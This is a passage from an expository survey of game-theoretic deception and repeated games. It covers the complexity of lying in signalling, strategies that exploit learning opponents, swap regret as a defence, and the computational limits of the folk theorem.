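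Random values rarely belong to a solution, so Sam also announces a shift that turns them into part of one. To make both players use this shift, the game rewards each of them for correctly naming a secret bit attached to the shift they choose. Sam reveals the bit for only one shift, so players who choose another have to guess.

A player can fill in $\sqrt m$ values in exponentially many ways, so the game's size $n$ is about $2^{\sqrt m}$, and $n^{\log n}$ is about $2^m$. A method that finds Sam's rule in much less than $n^{\log n}$ time would therefore solve 3-SAT fast enough to contradict the ETH.

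### How lying widens the gap

For the theorem about lying, Rubinstein mixes two kinds of game. With probability $1-2^{-n}$, Alice and Bob play a trivial game in which Bob's safe action keeps Alice's payoff at 0 and all his other actions give her 1. Otherwise they play a serious game based on the puzzle, in which Bob does slightly better by giving up his safe action, but only if Sam's signal contains a solution.

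If a solution exists, Sam promises to send it in the serious game and to send a special "trivial" signal in the other, but he actually sends the solution in both. Bob then gives up his safe action, and Alice almost always gets 1. If no solution exists, no signal can make Bob give up the safe action, and Alice gets almost nothing. The solution is worth only about $1/n$ to Bob, but its existence changes Alice's payoff by almost 1. An honest Sam couldn't exploit this, because he would have to tell Bob when the game was trivial or leave him thinking that it probably was.

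### What survives without the ETH

The refutation of the ETH removed the support for the quasi-polynomial bound but didn't affect the support for the two NP-hardness theorems. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't speed up every problem in NP. In *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

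The new 3-SAT algorithms don't make honest signalling easy. By Rubinstein's reduction, a polynomial-time method for honest signalling would solve 3-SAT in time roughly $2^{\sqrt m}$, far less than these algorithms take. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the algorithms don't contradict, would still rule out such a method.

Bhaskar and colleagues, working independently of Rubinstein at about the same time, based a similar bound on the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture concerns a social network of $n$ users in which each pair are friends with probability one half, and then $k$ users chosen at random are all made friends with one another. It states that, for some $k$ well above $\log n$ and well below $\sqrt n$, no polynomial-time algorithm can find this group with any fixed probability of success.

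In the game, the network contains many hidden groups, and the unknown state is a randomly chosen user. Alice names a user and gets 1 if that user is friends with the chosen one. If Sam reveals which hidden group the chosen user belongs to, Alice can name another member and will almost always be right. Bob has other actions that punish Alice if she or Sam narrows the choice to a handful of users. A rule worth at least 0.99 almost always exists, but Sam has no fast way to find even one worth 0.97 unless the conjecture is false, because anyone with such a rule could use it to recover hidden groups.

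This rules out polynomial-time algorithms for some fixed error, but not slightly slower ones. Rubinstein considered the ETH more believable than the planted clique conjecture because the ETH concerned only the hardest instances of 3-SAT, whereas the conjecture concerns random networks, but the ETH was refuted first. Bhaskar and colleagues knew of no reduction between the two assumptions, so the refutation does not affect their bound. In September 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* still described the planted clique conjecture as well supported, with no polynomial-time algorithm known for groups much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Much of the evidence consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, so a new kind of algorithm could still succeed.

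Bhaskar and colleagues also proved, assuming only P ≠ NP, that no algorithm can get within every chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best honest rule in time polynomial in both the game's size and $1/\varepsilon$. If Sam cares about which actions the players take, and not just about Alice's payoff, then no algorithm can do so even in time polynomial in the game's size for each fixed $\varepsilon$.

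### Players who never suspect

Rubinstein himself lists several weaknesses of the lying model. Alice and Bob have to believe Sam. Alice can't reward Sam because she doesn't know he is helping her. The model assumes he wants her to win, perhaps because he loves her or owns some of her stocks. The game the players believe in may also have several equilibria. These all have the same value in that game but can give Alice different payoffs in the real one, so Sam's success may depend on which equilibrium the players choose.

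Trust matters a great deal in the store example. If Bob discovered the real rule while Alice still believed the alleged one, he would watch the full store every time. Alice would go to the other store with probability 1/4 and average a quarter of a unit, less than under any honest rule.

The difficulty of finding the best lie does not help Bob detect one. The lie about the stores takes no effort to find, yet Bob could never detect it from a record of Sam's signals, because Sam names each store half the time whether he is honest or not. Bob would need to learn what the stores actually held, which a single successful raid would show.

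In the games from Rubinstein's proof, the lie is hard to find, but the signal immediately makes it look likely that Sam is lying. Under the alleged rule, Sam sends a solution with probability only $2^{-n}$. For $n=30$, if Bob had thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance of this lie, he would be more than 99.9% sure of it after seeing the signal. Sam would look less suspicious if the serious game came up half the time, and the same proof would still show that it is NP-hard to get within nearly one half of the best lie.

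Rubinstein expects that if the game were repeated forever, Alice and Bob would eventually stop believing Sam's signals, so that only honest signalling would be possible. If it were repeated only finitely many times, they might see partial evidence, such as how often he had sent each signal, and would have to test whether those frequencies fit the rule he had announced. A mechanic who calls every car excellent would soon fail this test, but Sam would not if he swapped the names of the stores.

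Rubinstein also leaves to future research the questions of when honesty is Sam's best policy, or close to it, and how to design an effective punishment for lying. Later researchers have studied lying over several rounds in other settings. For example, Bilinski and colleagues published a game about deception in computer security in 2019. *Hallmarks of Deception in Asset-Exchange Models* (2024) cites it alongside Rubinstein's paper.

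## Misleading an opponent who learns from past play

Sam could deceive Alice and Bob because they believed the rule he had published. A player can also mislead an opponent without announcing anything, by acting one way until the opponent relies on it and then doing something else, as the guard who stood at South for seven nights did. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. It examines how much a player can gain from this kind of deception and how hard it is to compute her best sequence of actions.

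### Learners who count

A deceiver and a learner play the same game for $T$ rounds. The learner is count-based if his choice, which may be a mixed strategy, depends only on how many times the deceiver has played each of her actions. A learner with limited memory counts only the last $m$ rounds.

One classic count-based rule is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), also known as follow-the-leader. Before each round, the learner scores each of his actions by adding up what it would have earned against all the deceiver's past actions. He plays the action with the highest score and breaks ties in a fixed order. This rule is the best way to play against someone who draws every action independently from the same distribution. The learner falsely believes that the deceiver plays this way.

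Ahmadi and colleagues call play non-deceptive if a player announces a mixed strategy and sticks to it. The most she can earn this way is her Stackelberg value, the payoff of a leader who commits to the best mixed strategy. If $V$ is that value per round, $u_D$ is the deceiver's payoff and $b_t$ is the learner's response to her first $t-1$ actions, her deception bonus is

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}u_D(a_t,b_t)-TV.$$

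Randomising is not deceptive under this definition. Other researchers often treat it as deception, for example when they study bluffing in Kuhn poker, a very simple version of poker. Ahmadi and colleagues see it only as a way to be unpredictable. An opponent who knows how often a player bluffs can't tell whether she is bluffing now, but he isn't wrong about how she plays. Ahmadi and colleagues could have required an honest player to announce each action in advance, but her opponent could then exploit her, because in many zero-sum games the only optimal strategies are mixed.

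### Ten rounds of a guessing game

In one of their games, the deceiver plays a or b, and the learner either guesses which or passes. The deceiver's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Learner guesses a | Learner guesses b | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays a | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, $\varepsilon/T$ |
| Deceiver plays b | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, $\varepsilon/T$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, so the learner would earn less than one unit in total by passing every time. If the deceiver announces that she will play a and b equally often, he passes and she gets 0. No other announcement gives her more, because he would guess the more likely action whenever that earned him more than passing.

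Against a learner who uses ERM, she can simply alternate, starting with b:

| Round | Her earlier a's and b's | Learner's response | She plays | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Guesses a | b | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | Guesses b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Passes | b | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Guesses b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | Passes | b | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | Guesses b | a | 1 |
| 7 | 3 and 3 | Passes | b | 0 |
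| 8 | 3 and 4 | Guesses b | a | 1 |
| 9 | 4 and 4 | Passes | b | 0 |
| 10 | 4 and 5 | Guesses b | a | 1 |

In round 1 every score is zero, and the tie-breaking order puts a first. After that, whenever the counts are level, both guesses score zero and passing scores slightly more. When b is one ahead, the learner guesses b and the deceiver plays a. The deceiver earns 6 in total, the most any sequence can earn in ten rounds. In a longer game she gains one unit every two rounds, so the bonus grows in proportion to $T$.

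Anyone who looked at the order of her actions would soon notice the pattern, but an ERM learner discards the order, so her play looks to it like a series of coin tosses.

### How large the bonus can be

The bonus has no upper limit. For example, the deceiver could have a third action that takes a prize $B$ from the learner if he passes and otherwise does nothing. She earns 2 by playing b and then a, and takes the prize when he passes in round 3. He never passes again, so she earns 1 in every later round by playing whatever he doesn't guess, for a total of $T-1+B$. If she announced her strategy, she could use the third action only very rarely without deterring him from passing, and she would earn less than $\varepsilon$ over the whole game.

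In other games there is no bonus. If one of the learner's actions is best for him whatever the deceiver does, he always plays it, regardless of her past play.

Deception can also require great patience. In another game from the paper, the deceiver has four numbered actions, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and a fifth called Done. She earns a prize if both players choose Done in the same round, and nothing otherwise. Each time she plays a number, it scores that many points. The learner has a pair of actions for comparing 11's total with each of the other three totals, and one of the pair looks attractive whenever the totals differ. He chooses Done only when all the totals are level. If $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the numbers of times she has played the four actions, this means that

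$$11c_1=13c_2=17c_3=19c_4.$$

In the smallest solution, she plays them 4,199, 3,553, 2,717 and 2,431 times, so she earns nothing for 12,900 rounds and collects the prize in round 12,901. She would never win it by repeating a short cycle of actions.

### Computing the best sequence

Because the learner ignores order, the deceiver doesn't have to examine every sequence. Let $W(c)$ be the most she can have earned after playing her actions the numbers of times listed in $c$. Her latest action must be one of those she has played, so

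$$W(c)=\max_{i:\,c_i\ge 1}\left[W(c-e_i)+u_D\big(a_i,f(c-e_i)\big)\right],$$

where $c-e_i$ is the list with one fewer use of action $a_i$, and $f$ gives the learner's response to that list. A dynamic program fills in these values from the shortest histories to the longest. For the ten-round guessing game, it needs 66 pairs of counts instead of 1,024 sequences.

If the deceiver has $k_D$ actions and the learner has $k_L$, this takes time proportional to $k_D^2k_LT^{k_D}$. That is polynomial in $T$ for a fixed number of actions, but it can still be a long time. For example, the game with the four numbers has about $3\times10^{18}$ possible lists of counts over 12,901 rounds.

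When the learner remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the order of the deceiver's past actions matters because she has to know which one he will forget next. An exact program then has to track her last $m$ actions, and its running time grows like $k_D^{m+2}k_LT$, which soon becomes impractical as $m$ increases.

Ahmadi and colleagues give a faster algorithm for long memories. It earns at least half the best possible total, provided that the deceiver's payoffs are never negative. The algorithm divides the game into blocks of $m$ rounds, so the learner's behaviour in a block depends only on that block and the one before it. It then finds the sequence of $2m$ rounds that earns the most in its second half, using the first half only as preparation. The deceiver repeats this sequence, so she earns as much in every second block as any strategy could. Either the odd or the even blocks of the best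 strategy contain at least half its earnings, and the algorithm chooses whichever set is better for her. For a fixed number of actions, the running time is polynomial in $m$. Whether an equally fast algorithm could guarantee more than half is an open question.

If the learner's memory is short and the game is long, she can do better by finding the repeating cycle with the highest average payoff. She then loses at most a fixed amount compared with the best sequence, however long the game lasts. In the game with the four numbers, by contrast, the learner never forgets anything.

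The deceiver may also not know which rule the learner uses. If he is deterministic and she has a list of possible rules, she can play sequences to which different rules respond differently, and cross off those that don't match his responses. A learner who randomises is harder to identify, because a single response is weak evidence. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest computing the best sequence of $2m$ rounds against each rule and treating the sequences like slot machines with unknown average payouts. A standard algorithm then balances trying each sequence against repeating the one that has done best. With $F$ possible rules and payoffs between 0 and 1, she earns at least half the optimum, minus an amount on the order of $\sqrt{FmT}+m$. This method assumes that she has a blank action that gives both players nothing, which she can play $m$ times to clear his memory.

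### Why the general problem is hard

These algorithms are fast only when the number of actions or the learner's memory is small. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm playing against ERM in general can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, or a payoff within $T^\alpha$ of the best for any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both results hold even in zero-sum games.

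The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle with $n$ switches into a game of $n+1$ rounds. The deceiver has two actions for each switch, one for each position, and an action called Done. The learner has an action for each switch, an action for each rule and his own Done. If both choose Done, the deceiver wins a huge prize. With three switches, the learner's scores after three rounds are:

| Learner's action | Score |
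|---|---|
| A switch she has set exactly once | −4 |
| A switch she has set twice | −2 |
| A rule she has obeyed | −4 or lower |
| A rule she has broken | 0 |
| Done | −3 |

Done has the highest score only if she has set every switch once and obeyed every rule. She therefore has to solve the puzzle to win the prize. The prize is so large that any algorithm guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best payoff must win it whenever a solution exists.

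The proof of the $T^\alpha$ result combines many copies of this game and makes each prize larger than the allowed error, so it doesn't show that deception is hard to plan when payoffs are moderate. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open the case of zero-sum games with whole-number payoffs that grow more slowly than $T$.

In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) had earlier shown that it is NP-hard to tell whether a deceiver can earn $T$ against ERM or at most $T-1$. Their proof allowed a much smaller error but used payoffs between 0 and 1. Their games are not zero-sum, and they left open whether the deceiver could efficiently get close to the best total.

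### The bonus in random games

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against ERM in games with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, averaging across 500 games for each setting. In zero-sum games the bonus was substantial. With 25 rounds, it increased with the number of actions, and with three actions, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. When the two players' payoffs were independent, the bonus was consistently low and hardly changed with the number of actions.

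They suggest that a zero-sum game with more actions is more likely to contain a very good reply to whatever the learner does, which the deceiver can use because she knows exactly what he will do next. With independent payoffs, more actions also create more outcomes that suit both players, which leaves less to gain from deception.

### Learners without regret

The learner in these experiments is easy to exploit because he never randomises. A learner's regret is the difference between what his best single action would have earned over the whole game and what he actually earned. In the ten-round guessing game, the learner's regret is just over 6, because he could have avoided all his losses by passing every time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that every deterministic rule has this weakness, since an adversary who can predict the learner's next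 action can always make it a bad one.

A rule is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ against every opponent. One example is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that a deceiver in a zero-sum game cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-regret learner. The large per-round bonuses that Ahmadi and colleagues found in random zero-sum games would therefore shrink towards zero if the learner switched from ERM to any no-regret rule. The same limit applies in every game where the learner has only two actions.

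With three actions, a no-regret rule may not be enough. Deng and colleagues give a game like this one, where the deceiver's payoff again comes first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver's Stackelberg value is 0. She wants the learner to play Right while she plays Bottom, but if she announces that she will play Bottom with probability above one half, he plays Mid.

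Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the learner always plays the action with the highest score. The deceiver plays Top for 500 rounds. Left's score is then 10, Mid's is −500 and Right's is 0. She switches to Bottom. After about ten rounds, Left's score has fallen to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn him 1 every round, but its score takes the rest of the game to climb back to 0. He plays Right for about 490 rounds, and the deceiver earns about 980.

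The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single action would have earned him more, so he has no regret, even though the deceiver exploited him for almost half the game.

Deng and colleagues prove that a similar plan works against every mean-based rule. These rules, which include multiplicative weights, rarely play an action whose score is far behind the best. In 2018, Mark Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller in a model of repeated sales can take the full surplus from a buyer who uses a mean-based rule.

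### How hard it is to exploit them fully

The plan in the 1,000-round game has only two steps, but the best plan can be much harder to find. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that if P ≠ NP, there is a fixed $c>0$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm playing against multiplicative weights can guarantee a total payoff within $cT$ of the best possible over $T$ rounds. Payoffs in their games stay between −1 and 1, and the shortfall can average at least $c$ per round. The proof is a reduction from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2.

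*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of mean-based rules. The deceiver may also randomise in every round, but she still can't guarantee coming within $cT$ of the best non-randomised sequence.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, they show that near-optimal play against a no-regret learner is easy. Each round, the deceiver plays a best response to the learner's current mixed strategy. She earns at least the value of the game, and his low regret prevents any other plan from earning much more. This is consistent with the theorem of Ahmadi and colleagues about zero-sum games, because that theorem concerns ERM, which is not a no-regret rule.

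None of these hardness results protects a learner from a deceiver who is satisfied with a simple plan that earns more than honest play.

### Rules that resist exploitation

A learner can protect himself by keeping his swap regret low. To find it, he takes all the rounds in which he played one action and calculates how much more he would have earned by playing the best one alternative in all of those rounds. He does this for each action and adds up the results. In the 1,000-round game, his swap regret is about 490, because he should have played Mid whenever he played Right.

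If the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the deceiver's long-run average payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value. To prove this, Deng and colleagues group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where he played Right, for example, the deceiver's actions form a mixture of Top and Bottom. Low swap regret means that Right was close to a best response to that mixture, so she earned little more than she could have earned by announcing that mixture.

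A method that Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published in 2007 turns ordinary learning rules into rules with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each of his actions. In each round he picks one copy at random and follows its advice, choosing the probabilities so that he consults each copy exactly as often as he plays its action. Hartline explains that this defeats the plan in the 1,000-round game because the learner starts collecting fresh evidence for Right when he moves to it, and Mid soon looks better.

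In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved that low swap regret is also necessary. If a rule can incur a swap regret of $R$, there is a game in which a deceiver earns at least $R/2$ more than her Stackelberg total.

Swap regret also helps detect deception, because a learner who knows his own payoffs can calculate it from his records. A high value means that he responded badly, but it doesn't prove that the other player meant to mislead him, since an opponent whose circumstances changed halfway through the game could have left the same record.

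Simpler rules may be enough in special cases. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* notes that some ordinary no-regret bidding algorithms, with suitable settings, already resist a revenue-maximising seller.

 

The same 2026 paper confirms that robustness in general games requires low swap regret. Low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee robustness, even in auctions. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) describes a bidder who does better than every fixed strategy in hindsight but can still be exploited.

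### What the safer rules cost

Low swap regret takes longer to achieve than low ordinary regret. With $N$ actions, standard algorithms reduce ordinary regret to $\epsilon$ per round in about $\log N/\epsilon^2$ rounds, while older methods for swap regret take about $N\log N/\epsilon^2$ (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, 2023). For 1,000 actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is roughly 700 rounds against 700,000, ignoring constant factors. The older methods' total computing time is also at least on the order of $N^3$.

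Dagan and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer rounds when $N$ is large and $\epsilon$ is fixed, but the number of rounds grows exponentially as $\epsilon$ shrinks. They also proved that this tradeoff is close to unavoidable, because any rule needs either nearly $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds or a number exponential in some power of $1/\epsilon$.

A learner with small swap regret can still be exploited. In an example of Hartline's, the deceiver earns 1 if she plays Up and the learner plays Left. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if she plays Up and he plays Right. All other payoffs are 0. Her Stackelberg value is 0, because he prefers Right whenever she might play Up. But if he always plays Left while she plays Up half the time, she earns 0.5 per round and his swap regret is only 0.005 per round. Low swap regret protects him in this game only once it is far below 0.01 per round.

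Mansour and colleagues show that an opponent can still exploit a learner with private types that runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type. They propose a stronger rule that resists exploitation, but its running time is polynomial in $N^C$, where $N$ is the number of actions and $C$ is the number of types. With five actions and ten types, $N^C$ is almost ten million. They conjecture that exponential growth in the number of types is unavoidable.

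A learner who limits his swap regret prevents the other player from earning more than the Stackelberg value, but he also makes it easier for her to discover her Stackelberg strategy. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), discovering it can take exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner. To see how he responds to a new strategy, she has to play it long enough to outweigh all her earlier play, so the history grows by a constant factor with each observation. In the same games, a learner with low swap regret reveals his best responses after a polynomial number of rounds.

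## Refusing to cooperate in repeated games

A learner with low swap regret limits how much a deceiver can gain from him, but this doesn't protect him from a player who openly stops cooperating. He needs a way to make refusing worse for her, and if they will play again, he can do that by refusing in return.

Suppose Ada and Ben, the two postmen, now work on opposite sides of town. Each night, each of them can carry the other's letters for their own side, or leave them at the post office. Carrying them is cooperating, and leaving them is defecting. Ada's payoff comes first in each pair:

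| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ada defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. On any single night, each postman does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

### The threat of permanent defection

Suppose the game goes on forever and both postmen use a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A unit earned tomorrow is worth only $\delta$ units today, where $\delta$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If Ada keeps cooperating, she gets 3 every night. If she defects, she gets 5 once and 1 every night after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

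$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives $3\ge 5-4\delta$, so the threat works when $\delta\ge 1/2$. The threat is also credible, because once Ben starts to defect forever, Ada can do no better than defect too, and vice versa.

### The folk theorem

The harshest punishment available to the other players is to hold a defector to his minmax payoff, the lowest payoff they can force on him when he responds as well as he can. If $\alpha_{-i}$ stands for the others' mixed strategies, player $i$'s minmax payoff is

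$$\theta_i=\min_{\alpha_{-i}}\max_{a_i}u_i(a_i,\alpha_{-i}).$$

Each postman's minmax payoff is 1, because he can always defect. In the game of the two stores, the raider's minmax payoff is three quarters of a unit.

The folk theorem describes what such threats can achieve. It got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. Conitzer's *Repeated games* presents the simplest version, in which players care about their average payoff over an endless game. A combination of average payoffs is possible in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by rotating through the outcomes of the game (it is feasible) and each player gets at least their minmax payoff (it is enforceable).

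The theorem does not predict that players will cooperate, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and so are some very unfair arrangements. Suppose Ben defects every second night while Ada always cooperates. She averages 1.5 and he averages 4. She still has no reason to defect, because he would respond by defecting every night, and her average would fall to 1.

### Finding an equilibrium for two players

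To use the folk theorem, players need a schedule of actions and a punishment for anyone who departs from it. With two players, both are easy to compute. A player who wants to hold the other to the minmax payoff can ignore his own payoff and treat the other's gains as his losses. This turns the punishment problem into a zero-sum game, which a linear program solves quickly. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, built on this to find an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game with average payoffs in polynomial time.

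Many schedules would work, so an algorithm has to choose one. The algorithm in Munoz de Cote and Littman's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* looks for the egalitarian point, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their minmax payoffs. Suppose Ben has more letters than Ada, so that mutual cooperation is worth 2 to her and 4 to him, with the other payoffs unchanged. The egalitarian schedule lets Ada defect on two nights out of seven while Ben cooperates, and both average $2\frac67$. Ben doesn't punish these defections because they are part of the arrangement. If neither player could gain without the other losing, the algorithm would have them both play defensively.

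Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the method to games in which each round is a series of moves, as when two players cross a grid. A round then has too many strategies to list, but a search that at least halves the remaining area of possible payoffs at each step still finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Why a third player makes punishment hard

With three players, two of them have to punish the third together. If they randomise independently, the victim's payoff depends on the products of their probabilities, so a linear program no longer applies. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that even approximating the minmax payoff is then NP-hard.

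Their proof uses a map of $n$ countries. Ada and Ben, the punishers, each name a country and one of three colours. Cal, the victim, picks Ada or Ben and guesses which country that person named. He gets 1 if he guesses correctly or if Ada and Ben contradict each other, either by giving the same country different colours or by giving neighbouring countries the same colour. Otherwise he gets nothing.

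If three colours are enough to colour the map properly, Ada and Ben can agree on a colouring in advance. Each then names a random country with its agreed colour. They never contradict each other, and Cal's chance of guessing correctly is $1/n$. If no proper colouring exists, they will sometimes contradict each other. They can make this rarer by favouring certain countries, but that makes them easier to guess. Either way, Cal can get at least

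$$\frac1n+\frac1{3n^2}.$$

For four countries that all border one another, this is 13/48 instead of 12/48. Anyone who could compute minmax payoffs accurately enough to notice the difference could decide whether three colours suffice for any map of this kind, which is an NP-complete problem. (The "map" can be any network, including ones that nobody could draw as real countries.)

This alone doesn't make equilibria hard to find, because players may be able to reach one without knowing the exact minmax payoffs. Borgs and colleagues ruled out that possibility with a second construction, in which they added a player to an ordinary game. They called this player the kibitzer, a word for someone who gives unwanted advice.

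In the game of the two stores, the guard and the raider would choose as before, and the kibitzer would name one of them and suggest an alternative action. If the alternative would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. Nobody earns anything else. Suppose the guard always watches North and the raider always goes North. The kibitzer can name the raider, suggest South and collect one unit every night. Every suggestion earns the kibitzer nothing on average only when the guard and the raider both use their equilibrium mixtures.

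The payments sum to 0, and each player can guarantee an average of at least 0. Everyone therefore gets 0 in any equilibrium of the repeated game, so the players have no shared gain to protect with threats. The original two players can deny the kibitzer a profit only by playing an equilibrium of their own game in every round. An algorithm that found equilibria of three-player repeated games would thus also find equilibria of two-player games played once.

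That is easy in the two stores' game, which is zero-sum, but not in two-player games in general. An equilibrium always exists, so theorists classify the difficulty of finding one using PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, rather than NP-hardness. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Borgs and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is just as hard, even when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1 and an approximate equilibrium is enough. So no efficient learning rule can be a best response to itself in all such games, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm.

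Some kinds of game are easier. If all players have the same few actions and care only about how many others choose each one, an algorithm can approximate the minmax payoffs. Roth, Balcan and colleagues showed in *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) that approximate equilibria can be found efficiently for any number of players when they move in turn instead of simultaneously.

### Punishers who share a secret

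In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Borgs and colleagues count a set of strategies as an approximate equilibrium only if no player can gain more than a small amount by switching to another strategy, however long that strategy takes to compute. Halpern and colleagues consider only alternatives that a polynomial-time player could carry out. They argue that players too limited to find an equilibrium are also too limited to use every conceivable way of cheating.

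Their only other change is to let players remember private information, such as the results of earlier coin tosses. They say this would make no real difference without the first change, because a player with unlimited computing power could reconstruct what it needed.

With these assumptions, and if secure public-key encryption exists, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players. In the map game, if Ada and Ben share a random number that Cal doesn't know, they can use it to pick the same country and the same colour. They then never contradict each other, even on a map that has no proper colouring, and Cal's chance of a correct guess is again $1/n$. In general, punishers who share their randomness act like one player, so the punishment is again a zero-sum game that a linear program can solve.

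The difficulty is that Ada and Ben have no private channel. They can communicate only through their moves, and Cal sees those too. Halpern and colleagues solve this with a strategy in three stages:

1. Everyone follows a fixed schedule of actions until somebody departs from it.
2. Each punisher creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which only its owner can use to decrypt one. The punishers announce their public keys in code, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of them then chooses a random number, encrypts it for each of the others and sends it in the same way.
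3. The punishers use this number to generate a long series of apparently random choices, which they all know and Cal can't predict. They punish him with these choices forever.

Cal sees every move but can't decrypt the message in polynomial time, so he can expect at most slightly more than his minmax payoff. With unlimited computing power he could break the code, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem of Borgs and colleagues. In this method, computational hardness helps the players who want to enforce cooperation, but if P equals NP, no public-key code is secure and the method fails.

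The method is slow. With keys and messages of 2,048 bits, and one bit per round, Cal would have 4,096 rounds before his punishment began. The players must be patient enough that anything he gains in that time hardly matters.

A lasting punishment may also hurt the punishers so much that they would rather not carry it out. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version in which the punishment ends after a set number of rounds and everyone returns to the schedule. The punishers create new keys after each offence, so a player who learned one key would gain little. This scheme is related to, but simpler than, the secure computation that helps teams that include a saboteur.

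### When everyone knows which round is last

All these threats depend on there being later rounds in which to carry them out. Suppose Ada and Ben know that they will play exactly ten times. On the tenth night, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. Nothing they do on the ninth night can change that, so they defect on the ninth as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier night, so they defect from the first night on.

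Defecting every night is the only equilibrium outcome, but the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that it isn't the best reply to every strategy. Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat, cooperating on the first night and then copying whatever Ada did the night before. Ada gets 14 units if she defects on all ten nights, but 32 if she cooperates on the first nine and defects on the last.

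Players with limited memory may be unable to plan such a last-minute defection. Game theorists model these players as finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Its current state determines its action, and its next state depends on its current state and the other player's action. The trigger strategy needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting forever.

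Suppose Ben uses the trigger strategy for $T$ rounds. Ada can beat steady cooperation only by defecting for the first time in round $T$. Until then she sees only cooperation, so her automaton must move to a new state each round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperation and never defect. It therefore needs $T$ states. If both players have at least two states but fewer than $T$, the trigger strategy is a best response to itself.

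Tit-for-tat is easier to cheat, because Ben's retaliation can help Ada keep count of the rounds. In a five-round game, an automaton with only three states can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second while Ben retaliates, keep cooperating through the fourth, and defect again in the fifth. It earns 16 units, one more than it would by cooperating throughout.

Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation can survive even when automata are large enough to count the rounds. His paper *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that, for any whole number $k$, some equilibrium gives each player within $1/k$ of the payoff from constant cooperation if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both automata have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states.

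Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended this in 1994 to much larger automata, with a strategy that keeps the players' memories occupied. The course slides *Rationality and Complexity* explain the steps. In the first $d$ rounds, each player uses cooperation and defection to spell out a random string, called a business card. In the next $d$ rounds, they even out any difference in their scores. They then alternate between cooperating for a while and proving that they remember both cards by playing back a combination of the two. Any mistake leads to permanent defection.

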